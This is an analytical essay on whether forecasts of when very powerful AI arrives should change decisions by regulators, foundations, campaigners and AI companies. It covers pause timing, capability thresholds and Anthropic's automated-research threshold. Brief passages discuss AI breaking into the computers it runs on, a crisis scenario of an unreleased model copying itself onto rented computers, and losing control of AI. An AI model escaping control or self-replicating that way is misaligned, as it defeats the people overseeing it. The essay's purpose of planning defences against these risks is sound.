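Narayanan welcomes the human bottleneck for a related reason. As long as people handle enough of the steps between tasks, they have chances to notice mistakes and keep control. He thinks fully autonomous self-improvement could remove those chances. He would rather regulate such self-improvement than limit computing power or try to define superintelligence.

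### An institution that takes three years to adapt

Suppose that a medical regulator takes three years to adapt to a change in AI. It has to study the problem, consult the public, write new rules and train its inspectors. When it starts, AI can complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour. If AI's time horizon doubles every $d$ months, then over the regulator's 36 months it grows by a factor of

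$$2^{36/d}$$

METR originally estimated that the doubling time $d$ was about seven months, but noted that it might have fallen to between three and five months since 2024 (*METR Time Horizons*). With a seven-month doubling time, the horizon grows about 35-fold while the regulator works. By the time its rules for one-hour tasks come into force, AI is doing tasks that take a person most of a working week. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon grows 512-fold, and AI is doing tasks that take a person about three months.

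The two paths can still end on the same date. Suppose that very powerful AI arrives in December 2035 in every case, and that the regulator starts work when AI reaches a level nine doublings short of it. A faster doubling time then means that the alarm comes later:

| Doubling time | The regulator starts | Its rules are ready | Time to spare before very powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | September 2030 | September 2033 | 27 months |
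| 4 months | December 2032 | December 2035 | none |
| 2 months | June 2034 | June 2037 | 18 months late |

A correct forecast of December 2035 would not have helped the regulator work out which row it was in. So someone could accept all four premises of the "distraction" reply, ignore the date, and still need to know how fast AI was improving. The doubling time would matter less if the regulator started before the alarm, but many institutions act only once a problem is visible.

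The example simplifies in ways that could make speed seem more important than it is. A time horizon 512 times longer doesn't mean 512 times as much danger or disruption. Some rules also keep working as AI improves. A law that makes a company pay for the harm its AI causes applies whether the task takes an hour or three months, though a rule that lists approved models may be out of date within months.

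The regulator could also become faster. If it needed only 18 months and AI's time horizon doubled every four months, the horizon would grow 23-fold in that time. That is less than it grew when the regulator took three years and the horizon doubled every seven months. AI could help by reading the evidence and drafting the rules, but it couldn't do much to shorten a public consultation or a court appeal. If those took two of the three years, and AI made the rest of the work ten times as fast, the regulator would still need 2.1 years, and the horizon would grow about 79-fold.

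## Which decisions depend on the arrival date?

A regulator that needs three years to adapt to AI has much the same work to do whether very powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2040, but it can safely delay starting only if the date is 2040. Premise 4 of the "distraction" reply is that the best actions are the same across all plausible dates. If that is true, governments, charities and students can stop reading forecasts, however accurate they become.

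### Brundage's case against more forecasting

In July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, argued in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* (Brundage, 2022) that forecasting AGI had been worthwhile but that more of it would add less and less. He was giving his own views, not the company's. He estimated that the question had already taken at least dozens of years of skilled work, and possibly thousands, and gave six reasons for doing less.

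One purpose of the early forecasts was to persuade people that AGI this century was a serious possibility, and Brundage thought they had largely succeeded. Anyone making that case in 2022 could cite surveys of AI researchers, government reports and a book by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's leading textbook. Brundage also thought that slightly better evidence of the same kind would not persuade the people who remained unconvinced. He didn't think their doubts mattered much, since governments often act without a consensus.

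Both points look weaker now. METR's study of Anthropic led many people to change their forecasts in November 2026, although it was a new kind of evidence, whereas Brundage was thinking of more surveys and trend lines. The audience was also less convinced than he supposed. When Holly Elmore's post *Enough about AI timelines* restarted the argument in April 2025, a forum user called tlevin replied that most people, including many who might make the crucial decisions, still did not expect AI to have dramatic abilities within ten years. In tlevin's view, careful forecasts had already got some of them to pay attention.

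Brundage's third reason came from his own work. He and his colleagues correctly and confidently predicted that AI would get much better at producing language and images between 2020 and 2022, but this didn't help them prepare much. They still had to study the risks of each system, some of which they could not have foreseen, and win over people who had ignored the forecasts. He linked this to a dilemma that David Collingridge described, in which people regulate a technology either before they understand it or after it has become hard to change. Collingridge recommended taking steps that can be reversed. But Brundage's example involves a warning of about two years and work that a company can do in months. Advance notice is more useful to someone who has to build a power station or pass a law.

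His fourth reason is premise 4. He wrote that whatever the date, people should improve how companies assess the risks of their models, get developers talking to one another, bring capable people into companies and governments, start serious regulation and do basic research on safety. Handling today's systems carefully also gives people practice for more powerful ones. He conceded that people should act differently if AGI were one year away than if it were a hundred years away, but thought the right actions were mostly the same for "a more reasonable range of possibilities".

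The width of that range matters a great deal. One reader of the post thought it hardly mattered whether AGI had a one-third or a two-thirds chance of arriving by 2050. Another asked about a 50% chance by 2050 compared with a 50% chance by 2027. That comparison was extreme in 2022, but by late 2026 it was roughly the gap between the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and the AI Futures Project.

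The first of those readers also disliked much of Brundage's list. They doubted that regulation would help and suspected that most attempts to place well-meaning people in AI companies had done harm. Brundage replied that he should have distinguished actions he thought were good at any date from actions that every reasonable person would support. An action can also be equally bad at every date.

His last two reasons are the weakest, as he acknowledged. In about ten years of policy work, he had seen few cases where a more confident forecast would have helped. But AGI seemed distant for most of those years, so a forecast had few chances to be useful. He also worried that people who spent too much time on speculative dates would damage their reputations. A reader objected that hiding honest views because of such small risks is a poor way to earn trust.

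### Projects that cost a fortune

Carl Shulman, a researcher known for his detailed accounts of how superhuman AI might change the world, disputed Brundage's fourth reason. He argued that some projects could use up all of a movement's money, and that whether they are worth funding depends on how likely AGI is within a given period. Doubling that probability can justify spending twice as much for the same result.

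Two forecasts of when AGI will arrive can lead to different funding decisions even if neither is extreme. Suppose a project costs $1 billion and does $8 billion worth of good if AGI arrives within ten years, but none otherwise. If the chance of AGI by then is 10%, the project does $0.8 billion of good on average and isn't worth funding. If the chance is 20%, it does $1.6 billion and is worth funding.

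Shulman's examples were funding a favoured AI company so it could keep up with its rivals, political spending, and expensive protection against pandemics, such as better protective equipment and systems for detecting new diseases. Brundage granted that funding an AI company depended more on the date than the policies he had listed did, and said he would mention it as a counterexample if he rewrote the post. He still thought it depended on the date less than it first appeared to, because a company that develops AI carefully could influence others even if AGI came late.

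The arrival date also affects work outside AI. If AGI has an even chance of arriving within 20 years, a technology that needs 30 years to take effect will probably come too late for the world it was designed for. Anyone comparing it with a quicker project should give it less than half the weight it would otherwise have.

### Is a plan that depends on the date a bad plan?

Elmore, of PauseAI US, goes further than Brundage. She thinks people have known for at least two years that the risk of catastrophe is too high and too close, and that they should now be working on solutions. She exempts *AI 2027* from her criticism of forecasts because it does much more than give a date. But she thinks a plan is "too finicky" to be worth pursuing if every small revision to a forecast upsets it.

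The 2026 forecasts illustrate her concern. The AI Futures Project tentatively plans to revise its dates every quarter, and that year it revised them in April, August and November. Someone who switched projects after each revision would have finished very little.

Elmore has seen people abandon projects that might peak in 2029 and spend months looking for quicker ones, which turn out to be worse. She thinks they forget that a project does good before it peaks. Suppose a campaign achieves 1 unit of good in 2025, 2 in 2026 and so on, up to 5 in 2029. If very powerful AI arrives at the end of 2027, the campaign will have achieved 6 units. A founder who gives it up, spends 2025 searching and then achieves 2 units a year will have achieved 4. If AI arrives at the end of 2029 instead, the totals will be 15 and 8.

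This is a good argument against panicking, but it doesn't show that the date is irrelevant. tlevin named several decisions that depend on it, starting with political strategy. If the current US administration will make the most important decisions about AI, campaigners need to persuade it. Another commenter, OscarD, considered someone who wants to specialise in influencing one party. Republicans are the better choice if very powerful AI is likely to arrive before the presidential term ends in January 2029. If it will arrive later, Democrats have roughly an even chance of holding the presidency, so learning to persuade them makes more sense.

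David Manheim, who sided with Elmore, answered that a society facing 90% unemployment or possible extinction needs the same policies whether it has five years or seven. He admitted the politics would differ. Elmore's goal of a pause may therefore be right whatever the date, but the best way to campaign for it depends on the date. The commenter calebp listed further questions a pause campaign has to answer, such as how fast to spend its money and whether a frightening accident will happen early enough to change people's minds.

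tlevin also asked whether the people who make the decisions will remember anything said in 2025. A well-publicised speech could influence someone who has to decide in 2027. By 2040, most of the audience will have left office, and an organisation that spent those years training experts would probably have done more good.

Elmore accepts that planning a career is one of the better reasons to follow forecasts. Benjamin Todd, who writes about careers and AI, thinks many people should keep building skills and organisations into the 2030s, because this can give them about ten times as much influence. If it does, long training is worthwhile when there is more than a 10% chance that the important decisions will come after it ends. If training only triples a person's influence, the chance must be more than a third. Both figures assume that the person achieves nothing while training. Elmore disputes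 this because she found at Harvard that a doctoral student has a flexible job and plenty of students to organise.

Donors face a similar choice. A foundation that earns 7% a year after inflation can almost double its money in ten years. If $p$ is the chance that very powerful AI arrives within $n$ years, and the money does no good after that, waiting is better when

$$1.07^{\,n}\,(1-p) > 1$$

Waiting ten years to spend money is better than spending it now only if the probability $p$ that AI arrives in that time is below about 49%. A foundation should therefore be willing to wait if it accepts a median arrival date of 2045, but not if it accepts 2030. The formula somewhat exaggerates the case for spending early, because foundations also learn by waiting and money may still be useful after AI arrives.

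The value of safety research depends on how closely future systems will resemble today's, a question tlevin thought better forecasts would help settle. A method for reading a language model's internal workings is likely to be useful if very powerful AI is a language model built next year, but it might be useless if Byrnes is right that such AI will learn the way the brain does. If very powerful AI is decades away, researchers could also try slow theoretical work that has no chance of producing useful results by 2027.

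None of these decisions requires a new plan every month. Todd agreed with Elmore about that, and another commenter thought it was worth distinguishing between 2, 5 and 20 years but rarely worth being more precise. Elmore's argument is strong against reacting to small changes in forecasts, but much weaker as a case that someone who expects AI in 2027 should do the same things as someone who expects it in 2050.

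### How much is a forecast worth?

Suppose a foundation thinks there is a 30% chance that very powerful AI will arrive early. It can choose a fast plan that pays for emergency work now, a slow plan that trains researchers for the 2040s, or a robust plan that does some good in either case. It compares the plans by how much good each would do.

| Plan | If AI arrives early (30%) | If AI arrives late (70%) | Average |
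|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |
| Fast | 10 | 3 | 5.1 |
| Slow | 0 | 12 | 8.4 |

Without a forecast, the foundation does best on average by choosing the slow plan, which is worth 8.4. With a perfect forecast, it would choose the fast plan if AI were coming early and the slow plan if it were coming late:

$$0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 12 = 11.4$$

So a perfect forecast adds 3.0, and the foundation shouldn't give up more than that to get one.

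Real forecasts are less reliable. Suppose a forecaster is right 70% of the time, whichever date is true. The forecaster will correctly predict early arrival with probability $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$, and wrongly predict it with probability $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. A prediction of early arrival therefore leaves the foundation with an even chance of each date. The robust plan is then best, with 8, compared with 6.5 for the fast plan and 6 for the slow one. After a prediction of late arrival, the chance of late arrival rises to about 84%, and the slow plan is best. The average result is

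$$0.42 \times 8 + 0.58 \times 10.14 \approx 9.24$$

The forecast adds 0.84, a little over a quarter of what a perfect one would add. It is useful even though it never leads the foundation to choose the fast plan, which would require a forecaster who is right more than about 85% of the time. A forecaster who was right only half the time would add nothing.

Now suppose the robust plan did 12 units of good at either date. No other plan would do better at either date, so the foundation would choose it whatever the forecaster said, and even a perfect forecast would not improve its decision. Premise 4 describes this situation. Establishing it requires showing that an action is the best available at every plausible date. Brundage and Elmore mostly show that certain actions are *worth taking* at every date, which is also true of the robust plan that does only 8 units of good. In that case, the foundation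 still loses something by ignoring forecasts.

### Jack Clark's "no regret" list

People on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, have quoted a list of "no regret" actions on AI. The list comes from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who published it on 24 March 2025. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 405*, an issue of his newsletter, named four things he had supported that would help whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040:

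- building up independent organisations that measure and test AI
- encouraging governments to monitor AI's effects on the economy
- investing in chip manufacturing and electricity generation
- improving security at the leading AI companies

Clark listed the four actions because he had begun to doubt that they were enough. He worried that powerful systems might arrive at the end of 2026 or in 2027, and thought the actions would "almost certainly not" be sufficient in that case.

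He then described more extreme steps that people would probably regret if AI came late. Companies could adopt security so strict that it made their employees miserable, but such security slows research, and tired staff may eventually abandon the rules. Governments could require outside tests before a company releases a model, though this could cause a backlash like the one against SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. To get politicians' attention, people could loudly demonstrate how criminals might misuse AI. But a demonstration can give criminals ideas, and politicians who hear alarming warnings that don't come true may ignore later ones.

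One critic on the forum quoted only the passage about costs and accused Anthropic of opposing safety rules because they might slow the company down. Another user supplied the context, in which Clark seems to be asking whether he should take the extreme steps more seriously. Readers have reason to check Clark's cost estimates, since his company would bear some of the costs. But his argument is useful whatever his motives, because Brundage had said he would reconsider if someone gave realistic examples in which different dates within a reasonable range led to substantially different policies. Clark gave three examples, using dates only a few years apart.

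The list also depends more on the arrival date than it seems to. Independent testing, better security and economic monitoring bring some benefit within months, but chip factories and power stations often take years to build. If a factory takes four years and construction began in March 2025, it will open in 2029, in time for every date on Clark's list but too late for 2027. Someone who wants AI to slow down may regret a new chip factory whenever powerful AI arrives.

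For the other items, the date affects how far to go but not whether to act. Every company that holds a valuable model should protect it from thieves. Whether its researchers should work in a building without phones or internet access depends on how soon the model could be dangerous and how long they would have to work that way.

Legislation is similar. Brundage listed starting on serious regulation among the things to do whatever the arrival date, which is plausible because lawmakers need practice. It is harder to say how strict the first law should be. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, fears that adopting bad rules too early could lock society into a poor arrangement for a long time. If very powerful AI is twenty years away, lawmakers have time to learn more first, and waiting does little harm. If it is two years away, a law as slow to take effect as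 the SAFE AI Act has to pass almost immediately.

### When should people call for a pause?

Shulman and Elmore both take the danger from AI seriously, but they disagree about when to pause. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Shulman said he had not signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, although he would have supported a later statement that AI posed a risk of extinction. He thinks a pause does most good once AI can automate much of the research that improves it. He expects changes to come very fast then, and AI may be able to break into the computers it runs on, so having six months instead of two to make a system safe could be enormously important. Politicians would also have much clearer evidence that they needed to act.

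Some simple arithmetic supports him. If AI research is moving at twice its old pace, a six-month pause delays progress that used to take a year. At ten times the old pace, the same pause delays progress that used to take five years.

Shulman also fears that an early pause could use up the opportunity for a later one. If only the companies most worried about AI stopped, the least worried would gain on them, and the same would happen among countries. When the careful companies later needed extra time, they might have lost the lead that would have let them take it. He would see a binding agreement among all the great powers differently.

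He also objects on political grounds, because people who worry about AI can ask for only so much before others lose patience. He thinks they should first ask for measures that add a lot of safety and annoy few people. He prefers more research on controlling AI, and government powers to stop companies from cutting corners in a race. He thought a six-month moratorium would achieve little and infuriate people who want AI's benefits quickly.

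When a reader put Shulman's view to her in May 2025, Elmore answered that trying to time a pause was "too galaxy-brained", meaning too clever to work in practice. She argued that politicians and the public need time to get used to an idea, and that after a serious accident people will see a pause as the answer only if they have already heard of it. She thinks campaigning creates political influence rather than using it up.

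One commenter supported her by quoting the AI researcher Evan Hubinger, who wrote in 2022 that US presidents who get laws through Congress tend to gain influence from doing so. The journalist Ezra Klein made a similar point about preparation when he told 80,000 Hours that "you need ideas on the shelf, not in your drawer". He was describing punctuated equilibrium, a political science theory that policy barely changes for long periods and then changes suddenly.

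Shulman's strongest argument is against *having* an early pause, particularly a voluntary one, while Elmore mostly defends *asking* for one early. A campaign can start today and ask for a pause that begins later, when AI reaches some agreed level. Elmore has also said that Shulman told her he objected to unilateral pauses, which PauseAI does not seek. These points remove much of the disagreement, but Shulman still expects a pause to do more good later, and Elmore doesn't think anyone can choose when it happens.

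Events since 2023 give Elmore some support. The open letter did not produce a pause, but it doesn't seem to have exhausted people's patience. By autumn 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were themselves calling for AI to slow down. No industry-wide pause had taken place, so these events don't test Shulman's worry about wasting one. Hubinger's point about presidents is also about people who win, and a campaign that fails repeatedly might lose influence.

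### What changes if the date is 2027?

If METR is right about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, Shulman's "later" may already have come. In response to METR's estimate, Lifland and colleagues called it incredibly urgent to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced models. Ideally, they wrote, the whole industry would pause first and an international agreement would follow. They had already published plans for slowing AI down, so the new forecast mainly changed how soon they wanted to act. Under a 2027 forecast, the main disagreement left between Elmore and Shulman is whether companies should stop before their rivals agree to.

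The forecast changes other decisions too:

| Decision | If AI probably arrives after 2035 | If AI probably arrives in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Train testers and develop better tests | Give existing testers access now, and perhaps make testing compulsory |
| Security at AI companies | Improve it without slowing research much | Accept strict measures that staff will dislike |
| Monitoring the economy | Design reliable official statistics | Collect rough figures from companies quickly |
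| Long training | Often worth starting | Worth it mainly if the forecast is wrong, or if the student can do useful work meanwhile |
| Philanthropic money | Keep much of it invested | Spend much more of it soon |
| Chip factories and power stations | New projects can open in time | New projects will open too late |
| Legislation | Try out rules and revise them | Pass simple rules that take effect at once |

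Clark argued that the first three kinds of work are worth doing in both columns. People would do them differently in each, though, and security would change the most. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China will probably be able to steal the training method, and perhaps the trained model. If they are right, the strict security that Clark listed among the steps people might regret becomes much easier to justify.

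If money loses its value once very powerful AI arrives, a foundation that took these forecasts literally would have little reason to save. A 7% annual investment return is far too small to make up for a 35% to 65% chance that such AI arrives before 2028.

But the same forecasts leave a 35% to 65% chance that it will not arrive by then, and many well-informed people expect a much longer wait. In the example of the three plans, the slow plan is best when the chance of early arrival is below 33%, the robust plan when it is between 33% and 71%, and the fast plan when it is higher. If "early" means before 2028, every probability in the forecasters' range favours the robust plan. A foundation with those payoffs that had been following the slow plan should switch to the robust one, but even the most confident of these forecasts would not justify the fast plan.

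## How can anyone plan without knowing the date?

A foundation can change its plans within months of a new forecast. A government that has to train inspectors or pass a law needs years, and the forecast it started from will probably have changed before it finishes. People who accept that nobody knows the date have suggested spreading effort over the whole range of possible dates, building abilities that would help in many different crises, or agreeing now on what to do when AI reaches a stated level.

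### Spreading effort over the whole range

In his Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues for spreading effort across possible dates. He thinks nobody should be confident in a narrow range, because well-informed people disagree so much about the date. His own 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, with a median of 2038. Even in Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, the next US presidential term was the most likely one for AI's arrival but had only a 35% chance. A planner who prepared for that term alone would have ignored the 65% chance that AI would not arrive then.

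Ord warns that officials may treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date they like. He compares them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Other officials may wait for the experts to agree. Ord doubts they will before AI is already transforming the world, when only the crudest responses will be left.

He recommends hedging, which means putting more effort into early dates than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. A simple model shows how much more. Suppose that each doubling of the effort spent on a scenario does a fixed amount of good if that scenario happens, and that this amount is $m$ times as large for early arrival as for late arrival. If $p$ is the probability of early arrival, the best share of effort to spend on it is

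$$x = \frac{pm}{pm + 1 - p}$$

If $p$ is 20%, early arrival should get 20% of the effort when $m$ is 1 and a third when $m$ is 2.

Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge too little against AI arriving early. People who already work on AI safety may be betting too heavily on early arrival, which leaves too few of them on slow projects such as founding a research field, writing a book or rising through a government department. One slow project is Giving What We Can, which Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord thinks this has done thousands of times as much good as his own donations would have.

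Ord also gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to have a real effect. He puts the chance that AI transforms the world within five years at about one in five, so a new book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Work done now is also more valuable because fewer people are doing it than will be later. Allowing for both, he guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time.

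His examples are all successes, and most books and organisations achieve far less, however long they have. The 80% figure applies equally to successful and unsuccessful books, but people choosing a long project should multiply it by a modest estimate of what the project would achieve.

If very powerful AI arrives late, the world will also have changed by then. By 2035 there will be another US president, and a crash may have wiped out today's leading AI companies. American export controls may have pushed China to build a strong chip industry of its own. Ord therefore advises people to be less attached to plans that depend on today's politics, and less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is in power. He also suggests spending less time on the daily AI news.

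Spreading effort over all the dates still requires estimating how likely each one is. If $p$ rises from 20% to 50% in the formula and $m$ stays at 2, the share for early arrival rises from a third to two thirds. A foundation can spend a third of its money on emergency work, but there are also decisions that can't be divided, such as whether a parliament passes a ban.

### Did the evidence of late 2026 narrow the range?

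Ord wrote his essay months before METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Cotra called that estimate the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years.

Suppose that such a finding is four times as likely if transformative AI is less than five years away as it is otherwise. Ord's 20% chance of arrival within five years would then rise to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 4}{0.2 \times 4 + 0.8} = 50\%$$

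His median would fall from 12 years to five, and a new book would keep only half its value. The chance would rise to 33% if the finding were only twice as likely, and to 71% if it were ten times as likely. With a factor of four, the far end of his 80% interval would fall much less in proportion, from 100 years to perhaps 60, because a fast year at one company gives little reason to think 2045 is more likely than 2085.

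The experts also still disagree, which was Ord's main reason for a broad distribution. He suggests that averaging several experts' forecasts is a reasonable approach. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually everything before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. Taking 50% from the first group's range and weighting the two groups equally gives at least a 25% chance of arrival before 2028 and about a 25% chance or more of arrival after 2050. This average is rough, because the panel answered before METR's study and the two groups define their milestones differently, but it is still very broad.

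Ord's definition is another reason for caution. He is forecasting AI that doubles the pace of science and technology in general, while METR measured the pace of AI progress at one company. The new evidence is a good reason to hedge more heavily towards early dates, but not to abandon every project that needs ten years.

### Preparing for crises without ranking them

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that governments should depend less on probabilities. They call the usual approach "predict-then-act", in which officials rank dangers by likelihood and impact, then prepare for the ones at the top. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19. The UK's national security risk assessment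 also leaves out new risks more than two years away. If officials expected a new danger in 2030, they would not include it until 2028.

Planners who don't know the date can use "monitor-and-adapt". They work out what they would need to be able to do in many possible futures, build those abilities, and revise the plan when they see signs they agreed on beforehand. The US Defense Department adopted a version of this in 2001, when it began to plan around how an enemy might fight instead of who the enemy would be. Dutch flood planners estimate how much sea-level rise each defence can cope with, then monitor the sea level and prepare the next defence in time. They don't have to know whether the water will reach that level in 2060 or 2100.

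The researchers give the example of an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto rented computers. Even without knowing how likely this is, planners can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether anyone has the legal power to shut the computers down.

They considered four kinds of crisis: people losing control of AI, someone using AI to seize power, biological attacks, and cyberattacks. For each kind, they chose three features with two possible values, such as whether anyone intended the outcome, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the $2^3 = 8$ combinations. This keeps the list from focusing too heavily on one threat, as happened in the 2000s, when 12 of the 15 scenarios that the US government used for emergency planning involved terrorism.

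The researchers then listed 65 abilities a government might need, such as cutting off a model that is already in use. For each scenario, they asked whether the ability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also scored its effectiveness and harmful side effects from 1 to 3. An ability counts as "no-regret" in a scenario if it is relevant and scores at least 2 for effectiveness and at most 2 for side effects. A government can apply a stricter rule to the same ratings, for instance by counting only abilities that would change the course of the crisis.

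Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under almost every rule. But when the researchers counted only decisive actions, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for cutting off a deployed model. A government that improved only its coordination would therefore look well prepared by most of these rules but might still be unable to stop a dangerous model.

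They first recommend steps that take few resources. Governments should decide now which institution will lead in each kind of crisis, and check that it has working contacts with AI companies, their suppliers and regulators in allied countries. For the worst cases, governments would also need ways to contain models and the computers and infrastructure they run on.

The researchers judged that governments could not improvise 12 of the 13 abilities they rated. Some scenarios in which people lose control of AI required as many as 12 abilities at once, with no substitutes, so one missing ability could make the other 11 useless. These results are very preliminary, because the team did the rating itself and had time to rate only 13 of the 65 abilities, with at most two ratings of each.

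The method also relies on prediction more than it appears to. If every scenario counts equally, one with a 10% chance of happening has the same influence as one with a one-in-a-million chance. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that this is a choice, and that adding probabilities would bring back the problem they wanted to avoid. They also acknowledge that a government can use the method to decide what to have ready, but not when to pay for it. No government can afford all 65 abilities at once, so officials still need some way to decide which ones can wait.

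### A threshold based on the pace of research

AI companies have tried to plan without knowing the date by using capability thresholds. A company says in advance what it will do when a model reaches a specific level of ability, whether that happens next year or in 2040.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research, which Anthropic can reach in either of two ways. The first is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is for AI progress to become twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest such rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models. This doubling counts only if automated research plausibly accounts for much of it and further acceleration seems likely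 if the trend continues.

Anthropic uses an example to explain what doubling the pace of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year, computing power for training triples and better methods make each unit of it three times as effective. Together, these multiply effective computing power by $3 \times 3 = 9$. A year at double speed contains two normal years of progress, so it multiplies effective computing power by $9^2 = 81$, not by 18.

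This threshold seems well suited to planning without dates, because it depends directly on the speed of progress. But Anthropic has struggled to define it. The February 2026 version described AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic later explained that readers could take this to mean doubling the productivity of its researchers, which is much easier than doubling progress. It reworded the threshold in April and again in July. The July version clarifies that the threshold is not met if AI dramatically speeds up research but something else, such as a chip shortage, keeps overall progress steady. Anthropic admitted in its notes on that change that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

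### What happened when Anthropic reached it

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking the models had not.

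On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors in an amended prospectus for its stock-market flotation that it had reached the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement. Anthropic said it had based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

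If Anthropic did cross the threshold by mid-July, it took almost four months to say so. At twice the old pace, nearly eight months' worth of normal progress would happen in that time. The delay is hard to avoid because, as Zinner explains, faster research shows up in test-score trends only after the research has happened. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards.

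The policy lets Anthropic act on forecasts as well as observations, which could give earlier warning, but outsiders can't check the forecasts. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for future models but could not describe them publicly because Anthropic redacted them.

Anthropic does not have to stop when it reaches the threshold. It plans to fund ambitious security research, keep records of all critical development work, and use AI to search those records for dangerous behaviour by employees or AI systems. It will also examine its models more systematically for bad goals and publish reports that an outside expert has reviewed.

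Before February 2026, a company in this position might have had to pause. That month, Anthropic dropped what it had described as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead, or if it needs to match rivals who have all shown that their most capable models are safe. Both conditions are hard to meet when the leading companies are only months apart.

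In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the old commitment was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic relax its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same level without similar ones. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit it had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive measures or a pause. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks, but on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

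Anthropic's announcement in November that it had reached the threshold fits this account of its incentives, since it came nine months after the company removed the pause that might have made such an announcement very costly. This is only one case, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose risks. But whenever a company judges its own progress, a stronger response to a threshold gives it more reason to deny having reached that threshold.

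In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects companies to use their own judgement whatever they have written down. He predicts that if a model crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects developers to take precautions with an obviously dangerous model that has not technically crossed a threshold. A company can slow down without a rule requiring it. At the end of November, Amodei announced a training delay that is not in the policy's list of plans for this threshold.

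Anthropic also had no higher threshold for AI research. Earlier versions of the policy set out protections for two levels beyond current models, but the new version covers only the next level. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as its current policy.

A threshold can replace a date only if someone measures progress reliably and someone acts on the result. The Maeslant barrier, which protects Rotterdam from storm surges, meets both conditions. A computer closes its two gates when the forecast water level reaches three metres above the national reference level. No one who profits from keeping the gates open controls the measurements, and the gates close without anyone having to argue for it.

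Governments could do more to measure AI and act on the results, but Mengesha and colleagues doubt that they are ready. Thresholds differ between companies and bind only the company that sets them, and outsiders have no reliable way to check whether a model has crossed one. Since August 2026, EU law has required developers to report serious incidents involving some AI systems. These reports help only if the officials who receive them can investigate and contain the problem.

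### What if the evidence comes too late?

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, expects many basic disputes about AI to stay open until it is too late to change course. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for *TIME*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, a figure he says is imprecise and reflects how many of these disputes remain open. He thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. He therefore wants to pause AI development now.

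If Irving is right, a rule that waits for proof of danger is useless. Suppose the only conclusive way to learn whether people can control a superintelligent AI is to build one. A government that promised to stop once it knew they couldn't would find out after it had lost control. His argument is weaker against thresholds that depend on earlier signs. METR found evidence that AI was speeding up research before any company had a superhuman AI researcher, so people got a partial answer to at least one important question while they could still act on it.

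People who decide to act without waiting for certainty could still reject a pause, for example if they thought the danger was tiny and the medical benefits enormous. The case for pausing is that people can resume development if they turn out to have been too cautious, but they can't reverse extinction. Even so, patients may die during a pause for lack of treatments that AI would have discovered. A pause is much more useful if researchers can settle some of the disputes during it. If they can learn the answers only by building the dangerous system, a pause delays the danger without reducing it.

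Ord agrees with Irving that people can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, but they disagree about how much to invest in the distant future. Someone who accepted Irving's window of two to ten years would give up many of the slow projects that Ord recommends. Ord's median estimate for transformative AI is 12 years away, so he sees an even chance that it will take longer.

### Starting before the alarm

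Even a reliable threshold comes too late if people start a slow response only when AI reaches it. Suppose a government wants new safeguards in place by the time AI can complete tasks that take a skilled person a month, or about 167 working hours. If the safeguards take $L$ months to prepare and AI's time horizon doubles every $d$ months, the government has to start when the horizon, in hours, is

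$$h_{\text{start}} = \frac{167}{2^{L/d}}$$

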